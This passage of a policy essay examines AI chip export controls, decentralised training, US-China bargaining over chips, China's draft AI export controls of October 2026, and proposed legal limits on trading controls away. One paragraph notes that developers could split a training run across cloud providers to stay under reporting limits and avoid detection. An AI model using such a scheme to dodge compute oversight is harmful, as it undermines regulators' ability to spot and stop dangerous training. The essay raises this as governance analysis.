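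In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) explain that newer algorithms can reduce the traffic between chips during training by up to a factor of 500. By 2025, startups had used ordinary internet connections to train models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents. In one case, the chips synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Some supporters of decentralised training argue that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies.

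The main objection to dispersal is that it also removes the means of stopping dangerous training. Without a central operator, nobody could shut down a model that was causing harm. Kryś and colleagues add that developers could split a large training run among several cloud companies to stay below each one's reporting limit. Infrequent synchronisation would make the split run hard to spot. They take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if models trained this way stay far behind the best ones and defences keep up.

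Dispersal is also a weaker remedy for concentrated power than it appears. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to adopt any training method that works well and to stay ahead because they own more chips. Few companies make consumer chips, so Washington could restrict those too if they became important enough. For now, dispersal would help small groups avoid oversight more than it would help countries end their dependence on American chips.

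### Less trust and more Chinese chips

Using export controls for bargaining and industrial policy makes it harder to persuade other governments to accept verification. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist location locks and remote shut-off, because these give the few countries that produce chips so much leverage. After the bargaining over the H20, Chinese officials could also reasonably ask whether an American safety limit was a starting position in a negotiation.

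Better engineering could address part of this concern. Aarne and Petrie recall suspicions that the NSA had deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs could each build a processor for the same chip, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. This would protect against a hidden backdoor, but not against a government that openly stopped selling chips. However, bargaining has not ended cooperation on safety. In September 2026 the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

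China is also replacing American chips. Nvidia had about 95 per cent of the Chinese market before the export controls, according to Jensen Huang, quoted in *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). By the first half of 2026, Nvidia had 34 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips and Huawei had 28 per cent, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Li reported in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026) that Chinese suppliers together had more than half the market by July, but Nvidia still led in chips for training the most advanced models.

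Using the controls for bargaining and industrial policy caused only part of China's switch to domestic chips. The 2022 ban gave Chinese companies a reason to switch well before Washington started bargaining, and a control meant only for safety would have done the same. The bargaining probably added to the pressure by showing that access to US chips could change with the trade talks. Loosening the controls did not restore Nvidia's position because Beijing preferred domestic chips.

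As Huawei makes more chips, American export law will cover less of the world's computing power. This is a bigger problem for Belfield's agreement, which might leave China out, than for one that China helps to run. Huawei's growth also leaves less time to develop hardware that can prove compliance. Ansari cites an estimate that the necessary features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If work began now, they would become common between about 2032 and 2034. Ansari thinks that sometime between 2032 and 2036, chip manufacturing could become too dispersed for the features to be imposed.

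### Controls traded away when they are needed

Safety would suffer most if a government gave up a control just as models became dangerous. Chips would also be worth most to a buyer then, and a president could get the most for them. The buyer would still have the chips even if the trade agreement ended after a year. If all of the roughly 879,000 chips that BIS approved for China had arrived and were as fast as an H100, they could have filled almost 55,000 clusters of 16. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors would have to make sure that nobody was combining those clusters into larger ones.

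Using chip controls for bargaining or industrial policy can be harmless to safety, or even help it. Officials who want data centres in the United States for industrial reasons also put them where American inspectors can reach them. But these aims can conflict with safety, as when the US government wants to sell chips to a country that will not accept inspections.

### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. The draft would ban exports of 14 and restrict the other 26. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, reports that a large model's core technology could be exported only with permission if the model used at least 10^26 calculations in training, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the world's ten best. The draft also covers some methods of designing AI chips.

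The controls would not apply to technology that developers had already published, and foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Exporters had to start registering some transfers immediately, while the ministries took comments until 15 November. On 22 October an account linked to state media said that the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

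The draft resembles the American Diffusion Rule, which also used a threshold of 10^26 calculations and exempted published models and online use. China's commerce ministry said it had drawn on common international practice. But China already had a catalogue of restricted technologies and its own reasons to expand it. 荣 stresses the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. The company behind it moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta, but the Chinese government blocked the deal. There is better evidence that China copied the form of American controls than that American bargaining led it to act.

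The ministry gave a safety reason, citing AI that could write and alter malicious software on its own. But 12 of the 40 technologies concern solar power, which is unrelated to that danger. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who said the update was needed to keep core technologies from leaving the country. China's controls thus mix security and industrial aims from the start. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, warned that Washington might retaliate.

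The draft could help or harm safety. A Chinese office that already reviews exports of the largest models could help enforce a limit that both countries had agreed on. It could also withhold export permission during a trade dispute, as Beijing has done with rare earths.

### Limits that might work

Congress could write a narrower purpose into the law than "national security", which under ECRA includes technological leadership. A safety law could name the danger and the size of training run it covers. The size threshold would need regular updates, because after two years of progress at the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a developer could get the same abilities with a ninth of the calculations. Congress took 14 years to correct its satellite rules, so it would probably have to let an agency change the threshold within fixed bounds.

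Published criteria would make it harder to single out one company by private letter, as BIS did with Nvidia and Anthropic. They would not stop a deal made openly, such as the one over the H200.

A ban on licence conditions unrelated to a control's purpose would address the problem most directly. Officials could demand inspections or security standards in return for a licence, but not investment, revenue or a trade concession. The ban would have to cover payments to any part of the government, including tariffs like the one on the H200. Someone other than the applicant would also need the right to challenge violations, since companies that want licences rarely sue.

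Expiry dates would force Congress to review powers that ECRA now grants indefinitely. But a deadline can become something to bargain over, as the one-year suspension of the Affiliates Rule suggests. Scher and colleagues also think a halt might have to last for decades. It would be safer to let officials' discretion expire while the basic limit on training stayed in force.

Shared control would do most to prevent one government from trading the controls away, but it would be the hardest to arrange. Its effect would depend largely on which decisions needed everyone's consent. CoCom's controls stayed strict because any member could block a sale. Under Wassenaar, any member can block a new control, which keeps the controls weak. If any one of several major states could license a chip to run, Washington could not switch off a foreign data centre to win a trade dispute. But a state that wanted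 to protect a dangerous developer could also keep that developer's chips running.
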